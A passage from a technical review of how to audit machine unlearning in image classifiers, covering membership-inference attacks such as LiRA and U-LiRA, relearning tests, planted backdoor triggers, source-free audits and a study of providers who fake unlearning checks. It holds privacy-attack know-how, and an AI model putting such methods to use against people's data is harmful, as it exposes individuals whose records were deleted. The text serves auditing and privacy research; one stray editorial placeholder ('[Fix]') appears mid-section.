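But the features of x₀ come from the record itself. Early layers in particular keep much of an image's detail whether or not the network trained on it, so a faithful copy may show only that the layer discards little. Running the same search on decoys would reveal this.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* describes an audit that uses no real examples. It feeds random lists of numbers to the final layer in place of hidden features, selects those that the layer classifies least confidently, and adjusts the layer using them as stand-ins for the deleted class. The stand-ins don't have to resemble the class. To a first approximation, a small adjustment helps if their mean points in broadly the same direction as the mean of the real class's features, so that the dot product of the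 two means is positive. The paper argues that recovery without real examples is stronger evidence that the network kept the class, because labelled examples can teach it a class it had forgotten. However, recovery was greater than in a matched retrained model for only some of the unlearning methods.

This audit produces no pictures, and many of its random lists could not come from any image, for example because they contain negative numbers where the network's features never go below zero. Searching through a generator would limit the audit to features that plausible images produce and give the tester images to inspect. It would also bring back the question of what the generator had already learned from its own training.

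Finding nothing at one hidden layer also doesn't show that a network has forgotten. In one MNIST edit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a linear probe at the edited layer explained only 1.4% of the variation between 3s and other digits. At the next layer, a linear probe explained 46%, because the information had survived in a form that the probe at the edited layer could not use. Even when the results at every layer match those of a retrained network, Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat them as a diagnostic for the chosen probes, not a certificate of forgetting.

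Yong and colleagues word their results with this caution. They compare an unlearned model's features with those of ten retrained models, then repeat the comparison on 10,000 random resamples of the ten. They report a detected difference if the unlearned model lies outside the retrained range in at least 95% of the resamples, "no signature" if it does so in at most 5%, and an inconclusive result otherwise. A generator test could use the same three categories.

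A detected difference from a retrained model does not necessarily mean that a network retained the deleted data. Yong and colleagues measure similarity to retrained models on a scale where 1 means essentially the same geometry. On the deleted class, the original model scored 0.580 and a held-out retrained model 0.800, but a model altered by amnesiac unlearning scored only 0.087. The altered model is much less similar to the retrained models than the original was, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it retained the class or scrambled its features more than retraining would.

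### A provider who prepares for the check

So far the test has missed residues by accident, but a provider may also want it to miss them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied whether dishonest providers can pass two kinds of check on exact unlearning in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. In backdoor verification, data owners plant marked examples in their data before training and later test whether the mark still changes the network's answers. In reproducing verification, the provider hands over a record of every retraining step, and a verifier repeats the steps.

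A dishonest provider can provably steer training towards a network that fits the full data while producing a record that uses no deleted data at any step and that a verifier can repeat without error. In experiments, this network also passed the backdoor check about as often as an honestly retrained one. A second, faster method passes the reproducing check only if the verifier tolerates small numerical differences, and the backdoor check detects it.

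The experiments are less alarming than the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the original model scored a perfect 100 on the deleted images and an honestly retrained one scored 83.6. The method that passes both checks scored between 82.4 and 83.8 across its versions, so it kept almost nothing by this measure. It also takes at least as long as honest retraining. On MNIST, one version kept somewhat more, with 98.2 against 96.4, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues report a larger benefit to the provider when the classes are unbalanced. It is debatable whether a network that never processed the deleted records retains them at all. The faster method kept everything, scoring 100 on CIFAR-10, but the backdoor check catches it.

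They deliberately left out evaluations such as accuracy, relearning time and membership inference, and did not study generators. Their theorems therefore don't prove that a provider can deceive a generator test. Proposition 2 is more relevant because it covers every test that depends only on outputs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues later cited the fragility result to support the broader claim that nobody can verify forgetting from the weights alone. They propose restricting how the provider computes the model. They fix the features before any data arrive and fit everything else with exact formulas. Training then involves no random choices, so anyone who holds the retained data can recompute the weights. Their shortcut for deletions matched full retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 requests they tried. Removing the randomness of ordinary training also makes cheating much harder for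 a dishonest provider, because the method that passes both checks depends on that randomness. The restriction lowers accuracy, which was only 49% on CIFAR-10 when the guarantee covered every weight. Using features from a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee then no longer covered the data used to train that network.

For ordinary networks, a tester can at least make it harder for the provider to prepare for the test by obtaining the weights before she reveals which generator, loss and layers she will use. She also needs to know that the network she tests is the one the provider uses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that a verifier can confirm that the network in the provider's record is the one in use. A participant who downloads a classifier and tests it at home has no such confirmation, and the provider could be serving customers a different copy.

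## Comparison with membership inference

Membership inference means deciding from a network's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. A participant who still has her photographs can use it to test a downloaded network without generating any images. She gives the network one of her photographs and checks how confidently it recognises her. Networks are often more confident on their training images than on similar new ones, so unusually high confidence suggests that the network still holds some information about that photograph.

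*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes membership inference as a canonical way to compare the outputs of unlearned and retrained models. The question changes slightly after a deletion. The record is known to have been in the original training data, so the tester checks whether the unlearned model still responds to it differently than to a record it was never trained on.

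### Two distributions for one record

Early membership inference attacks applied one confidence threshold to every record. Suppose almost any digit classifier gives a neat 3 a probability of 0.99, whether or not it trained on that image. A 3 with an odd loop gets 0.95 from classifiers that trained on it and 0.70 from the others. With a threshold of 0.97, the attacker flags the neat 3 as training data and misses the odd one, although only the odd one's score reveals whether it was in the training data. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, explain that setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves the attack.

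The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, does this in four steps:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models of the target network on random samples of similar data. Some samples include the record and others leave it out.
2. She gives the record to every shadow model and notes the probability p of its correct label. She converts p to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1 and makes them roughly follow a normal distribution.
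3. She fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. She computes φ for the target network and divides its density under the "with" distribution by its density under the "without" distribution.

In an invented example, φ has a normal distribution with mean 4 with the record and mean 1 without it, and the standard deviation is 1 in both cases. The target gives the odd 3 a probability of 0.95, so φ = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. The density there is about 3.8 times as high with the record as without it. If membership and non-membership were equally likely beforehand, the probability of membership is now 79%.

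A version that takes less compute trains models only on data that excludes the record, then estimates how often such a model would be at least as confident on the record as the model being tested. This closely resembles ranking an unlearned model among retrained ones, except that it uses a fitted normal curve instead of ranks.

### Adapting the attack to unlearning

An unlearned model fits neither of LiRA's two groups, because it trained on the record and the provider then altered it to hide or remove the record's effect. Hayes and colleagues therefore change the first group in their version, U-LiRA. They train each shadow model in that group with the record and then apply the provider's unlearning method. The second group still consists of models trained without the record.

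The change matters when an unlearning method overshoots, leaving the network worse at recognising a deleted record than if it had never been trained on it. Suppose the unlearned shadow models have an average φ of −2 for the odd 3, the models trained without it have an average of 1, and both standard deviations are 1. The tested network gives φ = −1.5, a probability of only 18%. Under ordinary LiRA, such low confidence would be a sign that the network never saw the record. U-LiRA gives a ratio of 0.883/0.044, or about 20, in favour of "trained and then unlearned".

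A positive U-LiRA result means that the network's response to the record is typical of unlearned networks and unusual for retrained ones. It doesn't mean that anyone could use the network to reconstruct what the record looks like.

Hayes and colleagues tested U-LiRA by training 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images. They ran each unlearning method on every classifier 40 times, each time deleting a different random set of 200 images from one class. Half of the resulting 10,240 networks per method served as shadow models and half as targets. For each image in the class, 128 shadow models had unlearned it and 128 had never trained on it.

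Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA with a common attack that learns one rule for all records. The common attack trains on the target network's outputs for half of the deleted images and an equal number of unseen ones, then classifies the rest. Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB, or after a method that fine-tunes on the retained data while pushing many weights to zero, the common attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which on its own would suggest nearly complete forgetting. U-LiRA almost always did better, even though the common attack had the advantage of training on the target's own outputs. Hayes and colleagues conclude that many unlearning methods produce networks that are easy to distinguish from retrained ones.

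*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* reports a similar result for language models. U-LiRA+, a version of the attack for text, could still detect unlearned passages with very high confidence.

### What an average conceals

Suppose a provider deletes 200 records and an attack does no better than chance on 190 of them but is always right about the other ten. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 100% = 52.5%. The provider could report that the attack hardly beats guessing, even though ten people remain fully exposed.

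Hayes and colleagues found large differences between records. Networks forget some examples faster than others, so a stopping point that suits one record comes too early or too late for another. Some methods reduced the exposure of certain deleted records and increased that of others. Two leading methods also increased leakage from more than half of the training records that nobody had asked to delete.

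*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (USENIX Security 2025) presents RULI, a method that uses a likelihood-based attack to measure both how well the unlearning worked and how much private information the network still reveals. The overshooting classifier above shows why it makes sense to measure these separately. It has become very bad at recognising the deleted 3, which many would count as effective unlearning, but this also reveals that the 3 was deleted.

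An attacker may also want to tell deleted records from retained ones, a distinction that U-LiRA's two groups don't cover. The attack in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) sorts records into unseen, deleted and retained. However, it applies one rule to all records, so its scores are averages, which can hide a few people whose records are exposed.

Likelihood-ratio attacks also probably look stronger in papers than they would be in practice. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that LiRA becomes much weaker when developers use standard techniques against overfitting, such as training on randomly altered copies of the images. Hayes and colleagues left out such copies to match earlier unlearning studies, and their classifiers reached only 73% accuracy on new images. A well-trained commercial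 classifier would probably leak less about its training data.

The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common members are among the candidates. Suppose an attack catches 5% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. If half of the candidates are members, 98% of the flagged records are correct. If only 1% are members, 34% are correct. That share falls to 9% if the attacker set the threshold on shadow models and the false-positive rate on the real target turns out to be 0.5%. Jebreel and colleagues report large drops of this kind. They matter most for an outsider searching many strangers' records. A data owner testing her own record starts instead from the probability that the provider's unlearning failed.

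One study found that, at very low false-positive rates, the set of records that LiRA flags changes a great deal from one training run to the next, so one audit could flag a photograph and a repeat could clear it. The ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable, so an auditor should report a record's rank as well as the verdict.

### Training the network a little further

U-LiRA uses only the network's outputs, so it cannot detect information in the network that doesn't affect them. In *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) look for such information by fine-tuning the unlearned network and observing how it responds.

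To test whether a network has unlearned a class, the attacker fine-tunes it on a few images of that class, together with retained data. She counts the training steps until the network recognises 75% of the images, and averages the count over four learning rates. A network that has only hidden the class should recover it faster than it learns a class it has never seen. In each trial, Xiao and colleagues compared one deleted class with five decoy classes that they had left out of training altogether. For a retrained model, the deleted class is as new as the decoys, so the attack should do no better than chance.

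To test individual records, the attacker fine-tunes the network on retained data only, at a tenth of the original learning rate, and then runs ordinary LiRA. The reasoning is that many unlearning methods leave a network in an unsettled state, and further training on the retained data moves it back towards its old behaviour. When records had been unlearned by gradient ascent, this fine-tuning raised accuracy on them by 14.85 percentage points.

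The table gives attack accuracies on CIFAR-20, which groups the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones.

| Network | LiRA, deleted class | Reminiscence Attack, deleted class | LiRA, deleted records | Reminiscence Attack, deleted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 52.3% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 51.4% |
| Random wrong labels | 50.0% | 95.5% | 53.2% | 57.1% |
| SalUn | 59.3% | 95.3% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
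| SCRUB | 50.4% | 68.8% | 57.6% | 63.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 61.6% | 71.0% | 61.8% | 72.9% |

After unlearning by training on wrong labels, LiRA detects no trace of the deleted data, while the Reminiscence Attack scores 95.5%. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that this kind of unlearning leaves the hidden features of a deleted class largely intact. The comparison slightly understates how well attacks on outputs can do, because this version of LiRA doesn't simulate the unlearning. An attack that does simulate it scored 61.4% on the same networks, still far below the Reminiscence Attack.

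The improvement is much smaller for individual records, and it nearly disappears for some methods. Every true-positive rate that Xiao and colleagues report for classes in CIFAR-20 is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests that the rates are based on only 16 deleted classes. That is enough to distinguish a rate of 95% from chance, but not to rank two methods that score 69% and 71%.

This attack normally needs the network's weights, as Skyeye does, but it could detect knowledge that no generator can render. For example, in the padded network of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the old features are connected through weights of zero, and a few steps of fine-tuning could make those weights useful again.

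### Where a retrained network puts the deleted class

A network retrained without images of cars classifies most cars as trucks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues based a test on this behavior, the Class Membership Inference Attack (CMIA), published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It uses new images of the deleted class, so the tester doesn't need the deleted records.

The tester starts with one to three retrained networks. For each retained class, she fits a simple rule that separates its images from those of the other retained classes using only the network's score for that class. If the deleted class is cars, she then applies each rule, such as the one for trucks, to pictures of cars and measures the share that pass. The retained class with the largest share is the nearest neighbour. Finally, she fits that class's rule to the unlearned model and compares the share of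 car pictures that pass with the share from the retrained networks.

| Network | 8s accepted as 3s (MNIST) | Cars accepted as trucks (CIFAR-10) | Beavers accepted as shrews (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 74.6% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuned on retained data | 58.7% | 76.7% | 56.8% |
| SCRUB | 8.1% | 9.7% | 7.5% |
| SalUn | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| TREW | 71.3% | 83.6% | 71.4% |

A standard membership test can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, networks unlearned with SalUn averaged 96.3 on such a test, close to the 100 of retrained networks. But unlike retrained networks, they classify hardly any cars as trucks, so anyone who knows how a retrained network behaves can tell the two apart.

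TREW, their own method, was built to pass this test. [Fix]

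## Comparison with behavioural checks

A tester who still has images of the deleted digit can give them to the unlearned classifier and count how many it labels correctly. This takes seconds and needs neither a generator nor the classifier's weights. Other behavioural checks compare the classifier's outputs with a retrained model's, test its response to a planted pattern, or measure how easily further training restores the deleted ability. These checks don't produce pictures, but several can find traces that a generator would probably miss.

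### Accuracy on the deleted data

After class deletion, accuracy on the deleted class should be zero, because a network retrained without 3s practically never answers "3".

The table lists Wang and colleagues' accuracies on deleted classes. The incompetent-teacher method trains the network to copy the answers that a second network, which never learned the task, gives on the deleted data. The attention method trains the network to match another network's attention maps, which record where in an image each layer is most active.

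| Classes deleted | Original | Retrained | Incompetent teacher | Attention | Their own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one of 10 | 99.74% | 0% | 0.09% | 29.16% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, one of 10 | 94.80% | 0% | 4.60% | 24.20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, one of 100 | 70.00% | 0% | 0% | 7.00% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 of 100 | 60.65% | 0% | 17.13% | 30.95% | 15.38% |

In the last row, accuracy alone shows that three deletions were incomplete, including one done with the paper's own method. Skyeye might well have missed them, because varied photographs are much harder to generate than digits.

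The retrained model is a good standard only if it is as well trained as the original. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy on the nine retained classes was 86.01% for the original model but 78.90% for the retrained one, although dropping a class should, if anything, make the task easier. *Source-Free Class Relearning* reports averages of 94.65% for the original model and 95.19% for the retrained one. Wang and colleagues probably trained their retrained model less well than their original, so their unlearned network's 78.78% is less impressive than its closeness to 78.90% suggests.

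A model retrained without the deleted records still classifies most of them correctly, so zero accuracy on those records is the wrong target for record deletion. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), a classifier retrained without 1% of its records correctly classified 94.22% of the deleted records and 94.34% of the test data. The original model correctly classified all of the deleted records, so complete forgetting lowered accuracy on them by only about six percentage points.

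In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones on deleted photographs and slightly altered copies of them. In one experiment, they deleted half the images of one CIFAR-10 class. A model retrained without those images misclassified 9.47% of them. A network that had only trained further on the retained data misclassified none, so it had forgotten too little. A network altered by gradient ascent misclassified 61.37%, which made it much worse on these images than the retrained model.

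The tester also has to measure accuracy on the retained data. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, a method called LUR had an AUC of 50.5% on a membership test, almost matching the retrained model's 50.0%. But the deleted records no longer stood out because LUR had made the network worse overall, reducing its accuracy on the retained data from 100% to 74%.

Accuracy tests use real images, so a weak generator can't cause them to miss traces of the deleted data. But they count only the top-ranked label, whereas a search with a generator can use a small probability for the deleted label even if that label never ranks first. A tester who has no images of the deleted class and knows only its name can still search a pretrained generator.

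### Distance from a retrained model's outputs

Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose a retrained model gives a deleted image of a 3 probabilities of 0.7 for "8", 0.2 for "5" and 0.1 for "2". One unlearned model gives the same digits 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. All three models are wrong, but only the first unlearned model behaves much like the retrained one.

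The L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is 0.14 for the first and 0.93 for the second. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two lists of probabilities p and q is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2.

It is zero for identical lists and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Here it is 0.007 and 0.29.

Wang and colleagues computed both distances after deleting between 2% and 12% of the training records, and reported that their own method came closest to the retrained model. Two retrained models differ from each other, so a tester needs the distance between them as a baseline.

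Output distance can detect over-unlearning, which Skyeye's rule cannot. A network that guesses at random on 3s and a properly retrained one may both yield a smudge, but their outputs on real 3s are quite different.

*Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat et al.) introduced the incompetent-teacher method and zero retrain forgetting (ZRF), a score that needs no retrained model. ZRF compares the unlearned model's outputs on the deleted data with the incompetent teacher's. It is useful when retraining is impractical, but it gives high scores to models that guess randomly, which a retrained model does not do.

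### Slightly altered copies of deleted images

Two networks can agree on a deleted photograph and still disagree on a copy with a little noise. Hsu and colleagues therefore made 100 noisy copies of each deleted image and computed

r = share the unlearned model labels correctly / share the retrained model labels correctly.

If the unlearned model recognises 90 copies and the retrained model recognises 75, the ratio r is 1.2. A ratio above 1 is called residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the deleted images showed residual knowledge at a perturbation size of about 0.03. Training further on the retained data left the ratio about as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent pushed the ratio below 1 even without noise, which is another sign of over-unlearning.

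The 7% is hard to interpret without a second retrained model. The retrained model's ratio is exactly 1 because Hsu and colleagues compare it with itself. A separately retrained network would probably also exceed 1 on some images. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that networks with a formal but approximate unlearning guarantee can still disagree with retrained ones near a deleted image. A few disagreements therefore don't show that unlearning failed.

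This check suits record deletion better than a label-guided generator because it starts from the record itself. It can also reveal a practical harm other than the exposure of someone's image. Hsu and colleagues describe someone who withdraws from a payment system based on face recognition. If the system still accepts altered versions of her photograph, an attacker might be able to pay in her name. However, the attacker needs a photograph to start from, whereas a generator might reveal her face to someone who has never seen it.

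### Planted triggers

In backdoor verification, a data owner marks some of her images before training, for example with a white square in one corner, and gives them all the same wrong label. After the deletion, she adds the same mark to new images and counts how often the network still gives them that wrong label.

A behavioural check can work with only a few queries, and it requires the network's top label for each query but no access to the weights. Suppose a network that never learned the pattern gives the planted label 10% of the time, and a network that learned it does so 95% of the time. If a tester makes ten queries and flags the network when at least five return the planted label, the false-alarm rate is about 0.16% and the tester almost never misses a retained trigger, provided the answers are independent.

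The trigger avoids a major weakness of generator tests, because a similar retained class or a generative prior is unlikely to supply her pattern, provided nobody else's retained images carry it. A generator rewarded for producing typical images would probably omit the square.

But the check covers only the planted pattern, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, it cannot prove that the network has lost the other features of the marked images. A classifier could stop responding to the white square and still retain the writer's odd loop. A trigger success rate of zero is not always a good result either. When Wang and colleagues varied the learning-rate setting of their own method, one setting reduced trigger success to zero but left overall accuracy at 33%. Another kept accuracy at 85% with a trigger success rate of 2.44%.

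Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how completely a trigger can disappear from a network's outputs while remaining inside the network. Besides the white patch, they tried two other triggers on CIFAR-10, a faint noise image blended into the photograph and a slight warp. Their defender had found only a tenth of the altered images but wanted to remove the trigger's whole effect. Retraining without the known images does not remove all of it.

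They instead edited a single layer, removing the directions in its features that best separated the known altered images from clean ones.

| Trigger | Success before the edit | After retraining without the known images | After the edit | After the edit to the last layer and one training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.6% | 94.8% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Blended noise | 99.9% | 99.9% | 7.8% | 100% |
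| Warp | 77.1% | 76.1% | 5.5% | 76% |

The edit lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.2 percentage points, so a tester looking only at outputs would have found little wrong. Yet one training step on 120 clean and eight altered images brought the trigger back. After the same step, the trigger worked only 1% to 2% of the time in a network previously trained only on clean images. The trigger took longer to return after edits to a middle layer, but ten steps were enough in every case the study tested.

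A generator guided by the edited network's outputs would probably have missed the trigger too. Fitting a new final layer to the hidden features can find it, but this test also needs a control. For the blended noise trigger, refitting the layer raised the success rate to 100% on the edited network, but also to 58% on a clean one.

### How quickly the network relearns

Relearning tests measure how quickly an unlearned model recovers its lost performance. Li and colleagues define relearn time as the number of passes over the data that the model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on the deleted data. A short relearn time suggests that the model still holds much of the deleted information. They consider the measure easy to understand but weak, partly because the exact point at which a network reaches its old accuracy can be misleading.

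Chundawat and colleagues addressed this with the Anamnesis Index, which they introduced in the same work as Gated Knowledge Transfer. Let t be the training time a network needs to come within α per cent of the original model's accuracy on the deleted data. The index is

AIN = t(unlearned model) / t(retrained model).

If the unlearned model needs 10 steps and the retrained one needs 100, the index is 0.1, which suggests that information remains. Successful unlearning should give a value near 1. Later relearning tests also compare the unlearned model with a retrained one but measure recovery in other ways.

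Hsu and colleagues counted the training passes a network needed to bring its error on the deleted records within 5% of the original model's. The retrained model took 17.3 passes on average (standard deviation 6.7 over three runs), and a network altered with SCRUB had not reached that level after 30. The network altered by gradient ascent took one pass, even though it had misclassified 61% of the deleted images. Its fast relearning suggests that it had kept a good deal of what it learned from the deleted records, although its low accuracy made it look as if it had forgotten far too much. General knowledge of the class probably isn't enough for a network to fit those records so closely after one pass.

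### Relearning without any images

The audit in *Source-Free Class Relearning* avoids training on real deleted data and uses only the unlearned network and the name of the deleted class:

1. The tester draws random lists of numbers, each as long as the list of hidden features that enters the final layer. She passes them through that layer until she has a large pool for each retained class, up to 500,000 lists in some runs.
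2. From each pool, she keeps the lists that the layer classifies most confidently, with their labels unchanged. She also takes the least confident ones and relabels them as the deleted class.
3. She freezes the earlier layers and trains the final layer on both sets.
4. She measures accuracy on real images that played no part in the training.

The uncertain lists tend to lie near the boundaries between labels, so the audit tests whether the final layer can draw a new boundary around the deleted class.

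Let g be the gain in accuracy on the deleted class, and k be 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the retained classes. The relearning score is their harmonic mean,

RS = 2gk / (g + k).

A gain of 0.60 with a loss of 0.05 gives a score of 0.74. The excess is the score minus that of a network retrained without the same class. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with each of the ten classes deleted in turn. DELETE is an unlearning method that relies on distillation, like the incompetent teacher.

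| Network | Average accuracy on the deleted class before the audit | Average after the audit | Largest excess score among the ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 32.7% | none, by definition |
| Fine-tuned on retained data | 0.0% | 32.0% | 0.18 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 23.1% | 0.11 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% | 0.12 |
| Random wrong labels | 12.8% | 71.6% | 0.58 |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 80.9% | 0.55 |
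| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.75 |
| Incompetent teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 0.77 |

Networks that never saw the class recover about a third of it, so the similar recovery after SCRUB is not evidence that traces of the class remain. The largest excess score can also mislead, because the highest of ten noisy differences is likely to be positive even when unlearning worked. For example, the fine-tuned networks have a largest excess of 0.18, although on average they recover slightly less than the retrained networks. The last four methods differ from retraining by far too much for noise to be the explanation.

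Wang and colleagues used the incompetent-teacher method to produce the MNIST classifier that recognised only 0.09% of images of the deleted digit. If the earlier result for this method also holds on MNIST, that classifier still separates 3s from other digits in its hidden layers, even though the deletion looks nearly perfect when judged by accuracy.

The audit is much less informative on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Retrained networks recovered 39.4% on average, and only two of the ten unlearning methods left networks that recovered more. An older attack, which uses five real images to rebuild the final layer's weights for the deleted class, recovered only 4.2% from retrained networks but between 37.0% and 86.2% from unlearned ones. A relearning test that uses a few real images can therefore reveal more than one that avoids them, provided it has a retrained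 control.

The audit can also fail when a provider deletes several classes, because an uncertain list does not clearly belong to any one of them. On CIFAR-100, the audit recovered nothing after DELETE removed five classes, but had some success after DELETE removed ten.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* states that it does not reconstruct the training samples. A high excess score shows that the hidden features still group the deleted class together, but not what its members look like. A tester could try to find out by using the relearned final layer to guide a generator. That layer would be relearned without real 3s, which would remove one source of false alarms, but the generator and discriminator could still supply the digit. This combination seems to be untested.

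### Recovering the labels of deleted images

In *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships*, Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who has the images that were deleted from the training data, but not their labels. The attacker first blends pairs of images and trains a student network on the unlearned model's predictions for the blends. Both networks then label all the unblended images. For each class, the attacker picks the images with the highest product of the two networks' probabilities and trains the student on them. An attacker with access to the unlearned model's weights also trains that model on these images. The attacker repeats both stages several times.

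Sui and colleagues deleted half the training images in each of five classes. The attacker's images were a mix of the deleted images and ordinary test images. These are the results for SalUn.

| Data and access | Deleted images recognised before | Deleted images recognised after | Test images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, outputs only | 11.7% | 61.5% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, weights | 11.7% | 99.7% | 82.9% |
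| CIFAR-100, outputs only | 22.7% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-100, weights | 22.7% | 94.5% | 56.4% |

The rise from 11.7% to 61.5% shows little about the deleted records, because the other half of each class stayed in the training data and a retrained model would recognise most of the deleted images anyway. The original model recognised 83.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images. SalUn had pushed accuracy on the deleted images far below that level, and the attack only partly restored it.

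The results with access to the weights are stronger evidence. The deleted and test images went through the same procedure, but on CIFAR-100 the attack recovered 94.5% of the labels for the deleted images and 56.4% for the test images. The weights therefore probably still held information specific to the deleted images. However, the deleted images come from only five classes, which may be easier than average, and Sui and colleagues do not report results for a model retrained without these images, which would show whether that explains the gap.

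A label-guided generator would probably miss such a trace because it generates typical members of a class. The label attack works only on images the attacker already has, and it reveals nothing about their appearance.

### An order for the checks

Some of the work has to come before the deletion. The data owner plants any trigger before training, and the tester saves a copy of the original model and sets aside comparable images that the network never saw. Once the deletion request arrives, somebody has to train the retrained controls, which serve all the later checks. The tester can then proceed from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

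1. Measure accuracy on the deleted and retained data. If a network still recognises a substantial share of a deleted class and the controls recognise none, the deletion has failed and she can stop. If accuracy on the retained data has collapsed, later results will be hard to interpret.
2. Compare outputs with the controls, query the trigger and, for individual records, run a per-record membership test and try noisy copies.
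3. If she has the weights, run the relearning tests on a copy of the network. No check of outputs can exclude information in the hidden layers, so she needs this step even if the network has passed everything so far.
4. Run the generator test, with the original model as a positive control, if she needs to know what the network could show a stranger.

After a thorough relearning test, an unrecognisable image from the generator adds little evidence of forgetting. A recognisable face could still matter a great deal, because it would show that the information left in the network exposes someone's appearance. When the deletion covers individual records rather than a whole class, an auditor can skip both the source-free audit and the label-guided generator, since the network is allowed to retain the class. An auditor who has no images of the deleted data should run the source-free audit and the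 generator test first.

Running more checks also raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfectly unlearned network has a 23% chance of failing at least one. The tester could lower each rate to 1%, but a rank comparison would then need at least 99 retrained models. It is usually more practical to choose one decisive check in advance and treat failures on the others as reasons to investigate further.
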